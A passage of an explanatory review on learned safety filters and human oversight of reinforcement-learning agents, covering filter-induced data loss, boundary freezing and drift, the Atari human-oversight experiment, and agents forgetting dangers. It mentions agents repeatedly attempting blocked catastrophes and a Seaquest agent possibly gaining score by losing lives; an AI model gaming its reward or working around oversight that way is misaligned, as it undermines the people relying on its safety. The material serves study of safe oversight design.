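# How a deployed safety filter cuts off the data needed to correct it

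## How a safety filter changes the data it is trained on

A safety filter is a module that checks each action an autonomous system is about to take and replaces the action if it predicts that failure would follow. Engineers use such filters on drones, walking robots and self-driving cars, where failure means a fall or a collision. Similar filters exist in software, such as the screen that blocks suspicious payments at a bank. The controller or agent that proposes the actions is called the nominal policy. It pursues the task, and its designers can leave safety to the filter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, shows that with a perfect filter, a nominal policy designed without regard for danger can still reach the best performance that safety allows.

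Engineers can't build a perfect safety filter for most real machines. The standard exact method computes safety on a grid of possible states, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous variables. For larger systems, engineers often train the filter on records of failures, near-failures and interventions, in which a person blocked, stopped or took over from the system. Near-failures are informative because they help show where failure begins.

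A safety filter that works prevents most of the kinds of events it learned from. Once it is running, crashes and close calls become rare and people have less reason to step in. If the filter's boundary between safe and unsafe is in the wrong place, the data that would reveal the mistake may never be collected, and a better learning algorithm does not solve this problem.

### What the filter computes

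A car travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 10 metres ahead, the car has not crashed yet, but nothing the driver does can prevent the crash. A state is therefore safe only if some course of action from it avoids failure for good. The safe set consists of such states, and some papers call the largest such set the viability kernel. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes this set for a simulated car on a small race track. The set shrinks inward from the edges of the track as the car's speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

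A learned filter has only a boundary estimate, its current guess of where the safe set, or the set of safe actions, ends. One common way to encode the guess is a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. In the step-by-step form that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) give in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every moment:

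$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \; \| u - u_{\text{nom}} \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x,u)) - h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the action that the nominal policy proposes, and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows if the system takes action $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero, increases from there, and never exceeds its argument. The filter picks the action closest to the proposal among those that meet the condition on the right. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

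Suppose $\alpha(h)$ is one fifth of $h$. When $h$ is 10, the next state must have an $h$ of at least 8. When $h$ is 1, the minimum is 0.8, and at the edge, where $h$ is zero, $h$ may not fall at all. The system can approach the edge in smaller and smaller steps but cannot cross it. A blunter design leaves the nominal policy alone until the system reaches the edge, then switches to a fallback such as full braking. This interferes less often, but Wang and colleagues note that it can make the motion jerky when the nominal policy keeps pushing outward.

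All of this depends on having the right $h$, and there is no general method for finding one. Some engineers train a neural network to serve as $h$. Others train a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the probability or value of future failure for a given state and action, and block actions it scores as too risky. Hsu and colleagues point out that a critic trained on a yes-or-no failure signal can learn only from failures, which makes it slow to train and impractical to train outside a good simulator. A critic trained on a continuous measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, also learns from near-failures. Learned filters come with no guarantee, and can let dangerous actions through or block safe ones. The more safe actions a filter blocks, the more conservative it is.

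### Round the loop

The life of a learned filter is a cycle of four steps: fit, deploy, record and refit.

The most useful data for the fitting step come from near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Almost any candidate estimate will correctly call a parked car safe and a car about to hit a wall unsafe, so such cases do little to separate a good estimate from a bad one. Boundary data are also the hardest to get. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result from optimal control to characterise trajectories that only just avoid a violation, and concentrates data collection around them. In simulation and in experiments on a racing task where a human and a computer share control, the learned filter converged faster and failed less often.

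The log of a running system can record the state, the proposed action, the executed action and what happened next. Without a filter, every proposed action runs and has an outcome to record, but once a filter is deployed, only the actions it allows do. This is called one-sided feedback, and it means that a wrongly blocked action leaves no evidence that the block was wrong.

The refitting step can work well in a simulator. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) describes such a loop for a self-driving controller. The initial barrier function was poor, with violations above 50 per cent. The researchers trained it, labelled the violations as safe or unsafe, added them to the data and trained again until new samples stopped helping, by which point it was much closer to a valid boundary. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from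 Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) also refit in rounds. They simulate the system with the current filter on, compare the result with expert trajectories, and revise their estimate of which states are unsafe. But they train the barrier function itself on trajectories from the unfiltered controller.

A simulated crash does no damage, so both loops can keep producing unsafe examples, whereas a deployed filter is meant to prevent them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure in a setting without physical danger. A predictor that uses little compute decides which prompts, reasoning steps or tool calls a compute-heavy AI model will execute, and the outcomes then train the predictor. In the worst case, the predictor scores a useful step as worthless, the AI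 model never runs it, and the score never changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end with a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models permits.

### Three kinds of record

The harm this loop does depends on what the engineers count as data when they refit the filter. A log can record observed outcomes, human judgements and the filter's own decisions under the same label, "unsafe", even though they differ greatly in what they reveal about the true boundary.

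An observed outcome is what happened when the system acted, such as the car stopping or hitting the barrier. Records of these outcomes are valuable because they can contradict the boundary estimate, but they exist only for actions the system carried out.

Human judgements can label situations whose outcomes are never observed. A test driver who brakes because the car feels too fast has labelled the situation without waiting for a crash. But the label records only the driver's belief, and nobody learns what would have happened without the braking. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes that where outcomes are missing, expert judgement can stand in for them if experts consistently judge that type of case the same way. This is reasonable where the experts are right. If every test driver brakes at a speed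 5 m/s below the point where braking is needed, their judgements will be consistent but wrong, and a filter trained on them will learn the same error.

The filter's own decisions are the weakest of the three. They enter the training data whenever the filter is retrained as though everything it blocked was unsafe. Banks are constantly tempted to do the same with fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that no one can verify the true label of a transaction once the model has classified it as fraud. If the bank labels all such transactions as fraud, the next model is trained on the previous one's false alarms. The paper's simulation starts with correct labels, but every later step includes wrong ones.

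Refitting a filter on labels that come from its own decisions can only confirm those decisions. Suppose a filter blocks every speed above some limit, and we label each proposed speed "unsafe" if the filter blocked it and "safe" if it did not. The old limit separates the two groups perfectly, so a classifier trained on these labels will find that limit again with no training error. The same would happen if the limit had been half or twice as high, so the labels contain no information about which limit is correct.

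Self-labelling can sometimes add information. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) lets a barrier function label new states for its own training. A state is labelled safe only if some action leads from it to a state that the function already scores as safe and that also resembles the training data. Self-labelling begins only after the first 200 of 2,000 training iterations, so that early mistakes do not spread. A model of the car's motion makes the labels informative by extending what is known about familiar states to their neighbours. But the paper acknowledges that wrongly labelled regions cannot be corrected from a fixed dataset, without fresh interaction with the system.

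### A car at a braking point

In a small example, a car approaches a fixed braking point 25 metres before a barrier and always brakes there as hard as it can. With the brakes described above, it stops in time from speeds up to 20 m/s and crashes at higher speeds. The nominal policy proposes approach speeds uniformly at random between 0 and 30 m/s. The log records only whether the car crashed.

Without a filter, about 333 of every 1,000 approaches end in a crash. About 133 of the proposed speeds fall between 18 and 22 m/s, close to the true boundary on either side, and neighbouring speeds in the log are about 0.03 m/s apart. The fastest safe approach and the slowest crash are therefore so close in speed that the log locates the boundary to within a few hundredths of a metre per second.

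Suppose we now add a filter with a limit of 15 m/s, which its designers chose because a nervous test driver took over on every approach above that speed. Because there is only one decision to make, the filter formula reduces to executing the proposed speed or 15 m/s, whichever is lower. Half of the proposals pass unchanged, the filter slows the other half to 15, and nobody crashes. None of the 1,000 executed speeds lies between 18 and 22, and the outcomes are consistent with any true threshold of 15 or above. Of the 500 proposals that the filter slowed, 333 would have ended in a crash and 167 would have been safe, but nothing in the log distinguishes the two groups.

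| Filter limit | Crashes per 1,000 approaches | Safe proposals slowed | True thresholds that fit the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 0 | About 20 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 0 | 167 | Anything from 15 m/s up |
| 22 m/s | 333 | 0 | About 20 m/s |

What happens to the limit of 15 now depends on how the engineers refit.

They might keep the test driver's old takeovers as unsafe examples and add the new safe stops, or they might train on the filter's own decisions. Either way, the safe labels end at 15 and the unsafe labels begin there. The boundary estimate then freezes, meaning that it stops changing because new data cannot contradict it, however many more approaches are recorded. (Roboticists use "freezing robot" differently, for a robot so cautious that it stops moving.) A log that also showed how much road remained after each stop would be more useful, since a car that stops with plenty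 to spare could evidently have gone faster, but crash-or-no-crash records don't include that distance.

A frozen filter also has a spotless record on the cases anyone can check, because every approach it allowed ended safely. That record is poor evidence that the threshold is right, since the threshold helped determine what was logged. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows a similar problem in medicine, where a model that doctors use to decide on treatment can keep its measured performance after deployment while its use does harm.

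Even a few observations made with the filter off may not change the estimate. Suppose the engineers switch the filter off for ten approaches between 15 and 20 m/s, and the car stops safely every time. Over 10,000 ordinary approaches, the filter will have blocked about 1,667 proposals in the same range. If the refit counts each block as an unsafe example with the same weight as an observed outcome, the ten safe stops will be outnumbered by about 1,667 unsafe examples, none of them an observed crash, and a classifier will treat the ten as noise.

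The estimate can also move with no evidence to move it. This is drift, and it can go in either direction.

Tightening is drift towards caution. Suppose a rule sets the limit after each round at 1 m/s below the fastest speed in the latest log. Applied once to the unfiltered record of safe stops, the rule gives a limit of 19, a modest safety margin. Applied to a car already running under a limit of 15, it gives 14. In the next round the fastest speed in the new log is 14, so the limit becomes 13. After fifteen rounds the limit is zero and the car does not move, although it never crashed. A stationary car is safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that achieves safety this way. In this example, engineers can easily prevent the drift by keeping the old logs. The fastest safe speed on record then remains 15, and the limit settles at 14.

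Some published methods include steps that could tighten a filter if it were repeatedly retrained. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits a barrier function to safe trajectories from an expert. Because these trajectories contain no failures, the method surrounds the region the expert visited with a thin layer of artificial points labeled unsafe. The certified region then lies inside the visited one. This is a sound precaution for a single fit to good expert data. If the method were repeated on trajectories from a system already under the filter, however, it would treat the filter's last limit as the edge of safety, and any margin inside that edge could compound from round to round. Yang and Sibai warn of a related effect in their own method, which learns to classify safe states as unsafe when the expert avoids them.

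Exclusion can also reinforce itself in intensive care. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gives a certain group of transplant patients a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung support for patients above 10 per cent, so these patients go without it and die. When the model is retrained on the new records, it puts their chance at zero. Unlike slowing a car, which does it no harm, refusing the treatment itself makes the outcome worse. The hospital at least has outcomes to examine, though they are misleading.

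Loosening is drift in the opposite direction, and it begins when old failures disappear from the training data. Perhaps the company deletes logs after six months, or the engineers train only on recent driving because the car has new tyres. With the limit at 15 m/s, the recent log contains only safe stops, so a classifier trained on it has no unsafe examples from which to learn a boundary. If company policy lets each new version raise the limit by at most 1 m/s, the limit can climb to 20 m/s over five versions without a crash. Crashes start at 21 m/s. The next refit includes these new failures and lowers the limit, but it can rise again once the company deletes them.

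A careless log can produce the same result more quickly. It might pair each outcome with the speed that the nominal policy proposed, when the car actually drove at the speed the filter allowed. Such a log contains 333 proposals above 20 m/s, all followed by a safe stop, so a model refitted to it will predict that 28 m/s is safe. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the clinical equivalent, an alarm for septic shock that prompts early treatment. When the treatment prevents the shock, the alarm appears to have overestimated the danger. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) uses a phrase from earlier medical work to describe such risk scores, "victims of their own success". According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), a score that is repeatedly refitted in this way may converge to an accurate estimate of the risk that remains once people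 have acted on the score. For the car, the model would correctly predict that proposing 28 m/s is harmless while the filter is on, but this doesn't help in deciding where the filter's limit should be.

The bottom row of the table shows what happens when the limit is too high. A filter with a limit of 22 lets through everything between 20 and 22 and slows faster proposals to 22, which is still too fast, so it prevents no crashes. (A filter that switched to a much lower fallback speed would do better, with about 67 crashes per 1,000 approaches.) With the limit at 22, the car crashes on average once in every three approaches, so the error is noticed almost immediately. After 1,000 approaches the log again contains safe stops just below 20 and crashes just above it, and a single refit on those outcomes corrects the limit almost exactly.

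Crashes therefore correct a limit that is too high, such as 22, but nothing corrects one that is too low, such as 15. A real boundary has many parts, covering different speeds, road surfaces and loads, and an initial fit will place some of them too high and others too low. If these errors are evenly split at the start, deployment exposes the permissive ones through crashes and leaves the cautious ones in place, so the overall estimate grows more conservative even though no step in the procedure favours caution. In practice the split will seldom be even, because a designer who has to guess a crash threshold has good reason to guess low.

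## An Atari agent whose human overseer was replaced by a classifier

In the braking example, the nominal policy kept proposing dangerous speeds however often the filter slowed the car. But an agent that learns from experience and is penalized for every blocked action gradually stops proposing such actions, so even the attempts a person could have labelled become rare. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment that measured how much extra human time was needed because of this shortage.

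The researchers trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn a task by trial and error from a numerical reward, on three Atari games. At the time, such agents typically needed millions of frames to master a game and made mistakes throughout. The researchers wanted an agent that could learn without a single catastrophe, defined as any action that a human overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

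Nothing terrible can happen in an Atari game, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer can prevent all of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, so they didn't need to be good at the game. The researchers expected their method to be less useful for dangers that can't be averted so late, such as a car that is already too fast and too close to a wall.

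### From the overseer to the classifier

For the first four and a half hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Two of the researchers took this role. At each step the overseer saw the screen and the action the agent proposed. If the action looked catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The log stored each screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action.

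The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network to predict those labels. This classifier replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game back at full speed. In the basic scheme, the person never returns. The classifier is a safety filter fitted to human interventions, and the game-playing agent is the nominal policy.

Because the filter used human judgements, it could work from the first frame. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts it with an earlier detector by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, which learned from the agent's own catastrophes and so could only reduce their number.

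The classifier scores each action, and the filter blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe was much worse than a needless block, the researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions too, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This simple procedure was enough in their experiments, but it detects needless blocks only when they hinder the agent's learning. If the filter wrongly blocked a part of the game that the agent didn't need, the procedure would not correct the error.

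The researchers also set fixed rules for replacing a blocked action. In Pong the paddle moved up, and in Space Invaders the agent made the same move without firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the filter always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent could never run out of options.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the filter, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An early version of the Road Runner classifier failed late in training, on states unlike those in its data. Correcting mistakes in its labels and retraining it cut the death rate about twentyfold.

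The Pong classifier also worked with agents of different designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered the game. A boundary estimate that was no longer updated after a few hours was good enough here, but Pong's boundary is very simple, just a height on the screen below which the paddle may not go. The overseer also saw examples early, because catastrophes can happen from the start in all three games. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the overseer had needed to keep watching until the Road Runner agent reached the second level.

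### The price of 120 examples

They express the overseer's total time as a product of three quantities:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. The ratio $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to label for each catastrophic one. An attempt that the person blocks still counts as a catastrophic example, so no catastrophe has to occur.

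In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. The classifier learned from 120 catastrophic examples, so the person labelled about 20,000 observations (166 × 120), which takes a little over four hours at that rate. The person saw an attempted catastrophe about every two minutes on average.

Attempts were this frequent because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to keep away from the forbidden zone, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this way, the same 120 examples would have taken

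$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ s},$$

or about 110 days of watching without a break. The average wait between attempts would have been 22 hours. An overseer who put in the original four and a half hours could expect to see 0.2 attempts, and would most likely finish without one example of the thing that the classifier is supposed to detect.

Both calculations use the same forbidden zone and the same number of examples. Only the agent's behaviour differs, and it multiplies the human time needed by about 600. A faster overseer could not make up for that, because Saunders and colleagues take 0.1 seconds as the least time a person needs per observation, which would save only a factor of eight. They also point out that an agent that learns more efficiently can require more human time to oversee, because it learns to avoid catastrophes sooner and so produces fewer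 examples.

In Space Invaders, the overseer's interventions kept the agent away from most of the cases the classifier had to learn. The agent starts on the left of the screen, near the first of three barriers. When the overseer blocked it from shooting that barrier, it stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right-hand barrier, so the log contained no examples of shooting those. The researchers estimated that the overseer would need about 70 hours to collect a full set of examples. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, and returned to the normal start after the oversight phase. This worked because they knew where the missing examples were and could place the agent there, so engineers who don't know which dangers are missing from a log can't do the same.

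Oversight also takes a lot of human time when dangers are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the agents of the time might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and that overseeing those frames would take a person at least a year. At 0.1 seconds per frame, it would take about 116 days of continuous oversight, or nearly a year of eight-hour days with no days off. At the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong, it would take more than two and a half years of continuous oversight. The researchers concluded that their scheme, as they had built it, would not scale to more complex games.

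### Why the agent kept attempting catastrophes

Whether a filter can eventually be removed depends partly on whether the agent learns to avoid the danger while the filter protects it. The researchers compared the filtered agents with agents that were penalized for catastrophes but, after an initial phase of human blocking, were free to cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game. The unfiltered agents' catastrophe rate fell, but it did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

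To find out why, they counted how often the filtered Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. The agent normally samples its actions from learned probabilities, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance. It also keeps learning, which might overwrite what it had learned about the forbidden zone. They tested both explanations by making the agent always take its most probable action, by setting its learning rate to zero, and by doing both at once.

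| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it kept learning raised the rate more than sixfold, perhaps because an agent that temporarily prefers a bad action will then take it every time. Switching learning off cut the rate to a quarter with random choice and to zero without it. Continued learning therefore explains most of the attempts, and chance explains a small part. The researchers also found that after an ordinary Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. They concluded that the agent was forgetting, a problem already known from deep Q-learning, another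 method for training such agents.

Even in Pong, the filter had to stay on because the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every hundred episodes. These attempts were too rare to supply much new data, and after the handover their only labels would have been the classifier's own blocks, which cannot be used to correct it.

### Cheaper ways to find the dangers

Saunders and colleagues end with a list of possible remedies, most of which they did not test. One was to use model-based agents, which learn to predict the consequences of their actions and might recognise a dangerous action without having tried it. A follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), combined such an agent with the human-trained classifier. In grid worlds, simple environments in which an agent moves from square to square, the combination reached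 fewer catastrophic states than agents without a model and needed less experience to learn the task. A grid world contains few kinds of danger, so this result is weak evidence of how the combination would perform where new dangers appear late. A later model-based method, *Look Before You Leap* (2021), trains several classifiers together to imitate a person's blocking decisions. It also aims to prevent catastrophes that a last-moment correction can't avert, which the 2017 experiments left out.

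Another remedy was to seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still watching, which lowers $\rho$ directly. Saunders and colleagues suggested that agents explore systematically and aggressively at first, or practise finding catastrophes in a simulation.

On a real robot, people can produce the failures themselves. In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), people operate a robot arm by remote control before it practises alone, and deliberately steer it into likely failures, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. They also record successful runs and recoveries from near-failures. The three kinds of demonstration together take 30 to 60 minutes per task. The researchers use them to train a safety critic and a recovery policy, which takes over during practice whenever the critic predicts a failure. Over three tasks, this reduced the failures that needed human help by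 73.1 per cent on average.

Causing failures deliberately takes an hour, compared with 110 days of waiting for them, but it covers only the failures that people think of beforehand. The protective parts then stay fixed, as in 2017. Li and colleagues do not update the recovery policy during practice because too few failures occur to learn from.

A learned simulator lets people see failures without causing them. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues had contractors explore a virtual 3D arena for 160 hours while trying to stay out of danger, and trained a neural network to predict what the agent would see next. People then spent 10 hours rating clips generated by this network. For the second round of ratings, the researchers chose clips that the current reward model scored as especially good or bad, so the search for catastrophes took place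 inside the simulator. In an arena with a cliff edge, this led to between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining events were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The method still takes considerable human labour, but nearly all of it goes into ordinary safe exploration, so the amount does not grow as catastrophes become rarer.

### When to call the person back

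Saunders and colleagues suggested that the overseer could also save time by taking breaks while the agent is far from danger, or in a region the classifier already handles well, and returning when it approaches something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, that might be when the agent is about to enter a new room. The rule for calling the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is a hard condition to meet. If the task allows delays, the filter could block any action that seems to lead somewhere unfamiliar and send it to the person to judge later. Needless blocks would then at least get a label from someone other than the filter.

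Later theoretical work has examined when an agent can safely ask less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never observes how risky its actions are and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L \, \| x - x' \|$$

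In this condition, $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at time $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take there. The constant $L$ limits how much safety the agent can lose by using advice from another situation $x'$, based on the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided. If the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while its rate of asking falls to zero. A single height limit like the one in Pong is simple enough, provided no adversary can choose each situation exactly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics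 via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

These proofs support a gradual handover, in which the person remains available for unfamiliar situations, over one that removes the person on a fixed date. The practical difficulty is recognising those situations. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes robot systems that let an operator judge when to step in and others that call for help when a learned estimate of risk or novelty is high, and notes that neither approach is shown to detect every unsafe state.

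Saunders and colleagues also proposed repeating the oversight phase, because the states that an agent visits change as it learns. Their experiments used only one phase, but their formula can be used to estimate how much human time a second would take. For a danger that the agent has already learned to avoid, another four and a half hours in Pong would yield the same 0.2 expected attempts. A second phase would take a practical amount of time if the agent had reached a region where it often attempts new catastrophes, but somebody would have to notice that change. Starting again with an untrained agent would make attempts frequent, but only in the states that an untrained agent reaches.

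Some recent robot systems have dropped the permanent handover. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm with an intervention agent that keeps learning alongside it and decides when automated helpers should take control. At regular intervals, the system withdraws all automated help and lets the robot's policy act alone. These trial periods grow longer after a run of successes and shorter after a safety failure. Without them, the helpers' successes could hide how capable the policy had become.

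Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 18.84 per cent for an earlier system whose intervention modules stay fixed during training. Regular trials may account for part of that difference, but the new system also has different helpers, and Lin and colleagues did not test it without the trials. A trial mainly checks whether the robot is making progress along a demonstrated path, with a person ready to override it. It can show that the robot no longer needs help with the task, but it is not designed to find where danger begins.

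## Agents that forget or misjudge the dangers they avoid

The Pong agent forgot about the forbidden zone, but this did no harm because its filter was a separate network that nobody retrained. The problem is worse when one network must both pursue the task and remember the dangers, or when the filter itself keeps learning. The learner's estimate of where danger begins can then shift even though the danger has not.

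*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks. Such a network estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Because it uses the same weights for all states, an update on familiar states can change its estimates for states it no longer sees. An agent that kept a table with a separate entry for each state would not lose the entries for states it avoided.

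As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they make up less and less of its training data. Suppose it has 100 catastrophes in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards. If the replay buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, the last catastrophe has dropped out by step 110,000, and from then on the size of the penalty for a catastrophe makes no difference. If the buffer keeps everything, then by step one million only one experience in 10,000 is a catastrophe, and only about one in every 300 batches of 32 will contain one.

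### A hill with an edge

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to isolate the effect. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes upward to the right. Each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Going past either end is a catastrophe and ends the episode. To play well, the player only has to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

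The deep Q-network quickly found a good policy and stayed away from the edge. With more training, it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that has lost its examples of falling is likely to predict that further right is better. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network kept failing at a constant rate, although a perfect policy never drops the pole. This is the same loosening as in the braking example, except that the examples of failure were lost without anyone deciding to delete them.

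The remedy is to take the memory of danger out of the Q-network. A second network, the fear model, predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It has two stores of its own. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, so dangerous states remain half of its training data however rare they have become in the agent's life. Its prediction then enters the value that the Q-network is trained to match:

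$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of catastrophe, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The fear model is a simple safety critic that makes dangerous states less attractive to the agent without blocking anything.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the result depended on how many states before each failure counted as dangerous. With a setting of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole upright. The researchers raised the setting to 20.

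They also tried a simpler fix, training the Q-network on catastrophic states more often than those states occurred. The resulting network did no better than the ordinary one. Apparently, keeping accidents in the training data was not enough, and the agent needed a warning attached to the states that come before them.

The results on three Atari games were less uniform. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe, and the fear model raised the reward in all three games. In Asteroids it also reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model improved rapidly. In Seaquest the death rate hardly changed, and they suggest that the agent may have found a way to score more points by losing lives.

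The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, the agent loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward. This limit is small when the best policy stays well away from danger. But Adventure Seeker used a $\lambda$ of 40, so if the best policy spends 2.5 per cent of its time near the edge, the limit is 1, the maximum possible average reward. The highest rewards in that game are next to the edge. The same problem arises in the paper's example of a robot barber, where the reward rises as the shave gets closer, until the razor cuts.

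### What stored examples leave out

A danger buffer preserves only what the agent has already learned about the boundary. If an agent has only fallen off the right-hand end of the hill, the buffer contains no example of the left-hand end. The labels also depend on what the agent did at the time. A player three steps from the edge can still turn back, but if an early, unskilled agent walked on and fell, that state stays in the danger buffer permanently. A later agent that avoids the state will never produce the evidence that the state was safe.

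Drawing half the training samples from each buffer can even raise the fear model's estimate of danger without new evidence. Suppose the agent has visited a certain kind of state 1,000 times, and a catastrophe followed ten times. The danger buffer holds 1,000 states and the safe buffer 100,000, so this kind of state makes up about 1 per cent of each. A perfectly fitted fear model would then put its danger at about 50 per cent, when the true figure is 1 per cent. Suppose the agent now stops visiting this kind of state, and the safe buffer grows to a million states from elsewhere. The state's share of the safe buffer falls to a tenth of what it was, while its share of the danger buffer stays the same, so the predicted danger rises to about 91 per cent.

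Stored examples also become outdated when the system changes. If worn tyres weaken the braking of the car in the earlier example from 8 to 6.5 m/s every second, its true limit drops from 20 to about 18 m/s, and the car would now crash at speeds between the two that are stored as safe. Better tyres would let the car stop safely at some speeds stored as crashes, so the filter would be needlessly strict.

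Recent studies of changing environments show both sides of this trade-off. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that a standard method for learning under safety limits forgot more of its earlier tasks than a method designed to retain them by discouraging changes to the network weights that mattered most before. A combination of the two, called Safe EWC, forgot less. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared Safe EWC with replaying old experience. Replay gave the lowest final reward, apparently because old data interfered with learning the current task. Replay looked fairly safe, but the safety limit was on speed, and an agent that has learned little moves slowly.

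*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes a procedure called optimistic forgetting. The agent refits its classifier of safe states after each episode and drops old data at regular intervals, or sooner if its reward falls too low. This removes outdated warnings, but it could also remove the last record of a real danger, because low reward may mean either that the old data made the agent too cautious or that the task has become harder.

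### A critic that keeps learning

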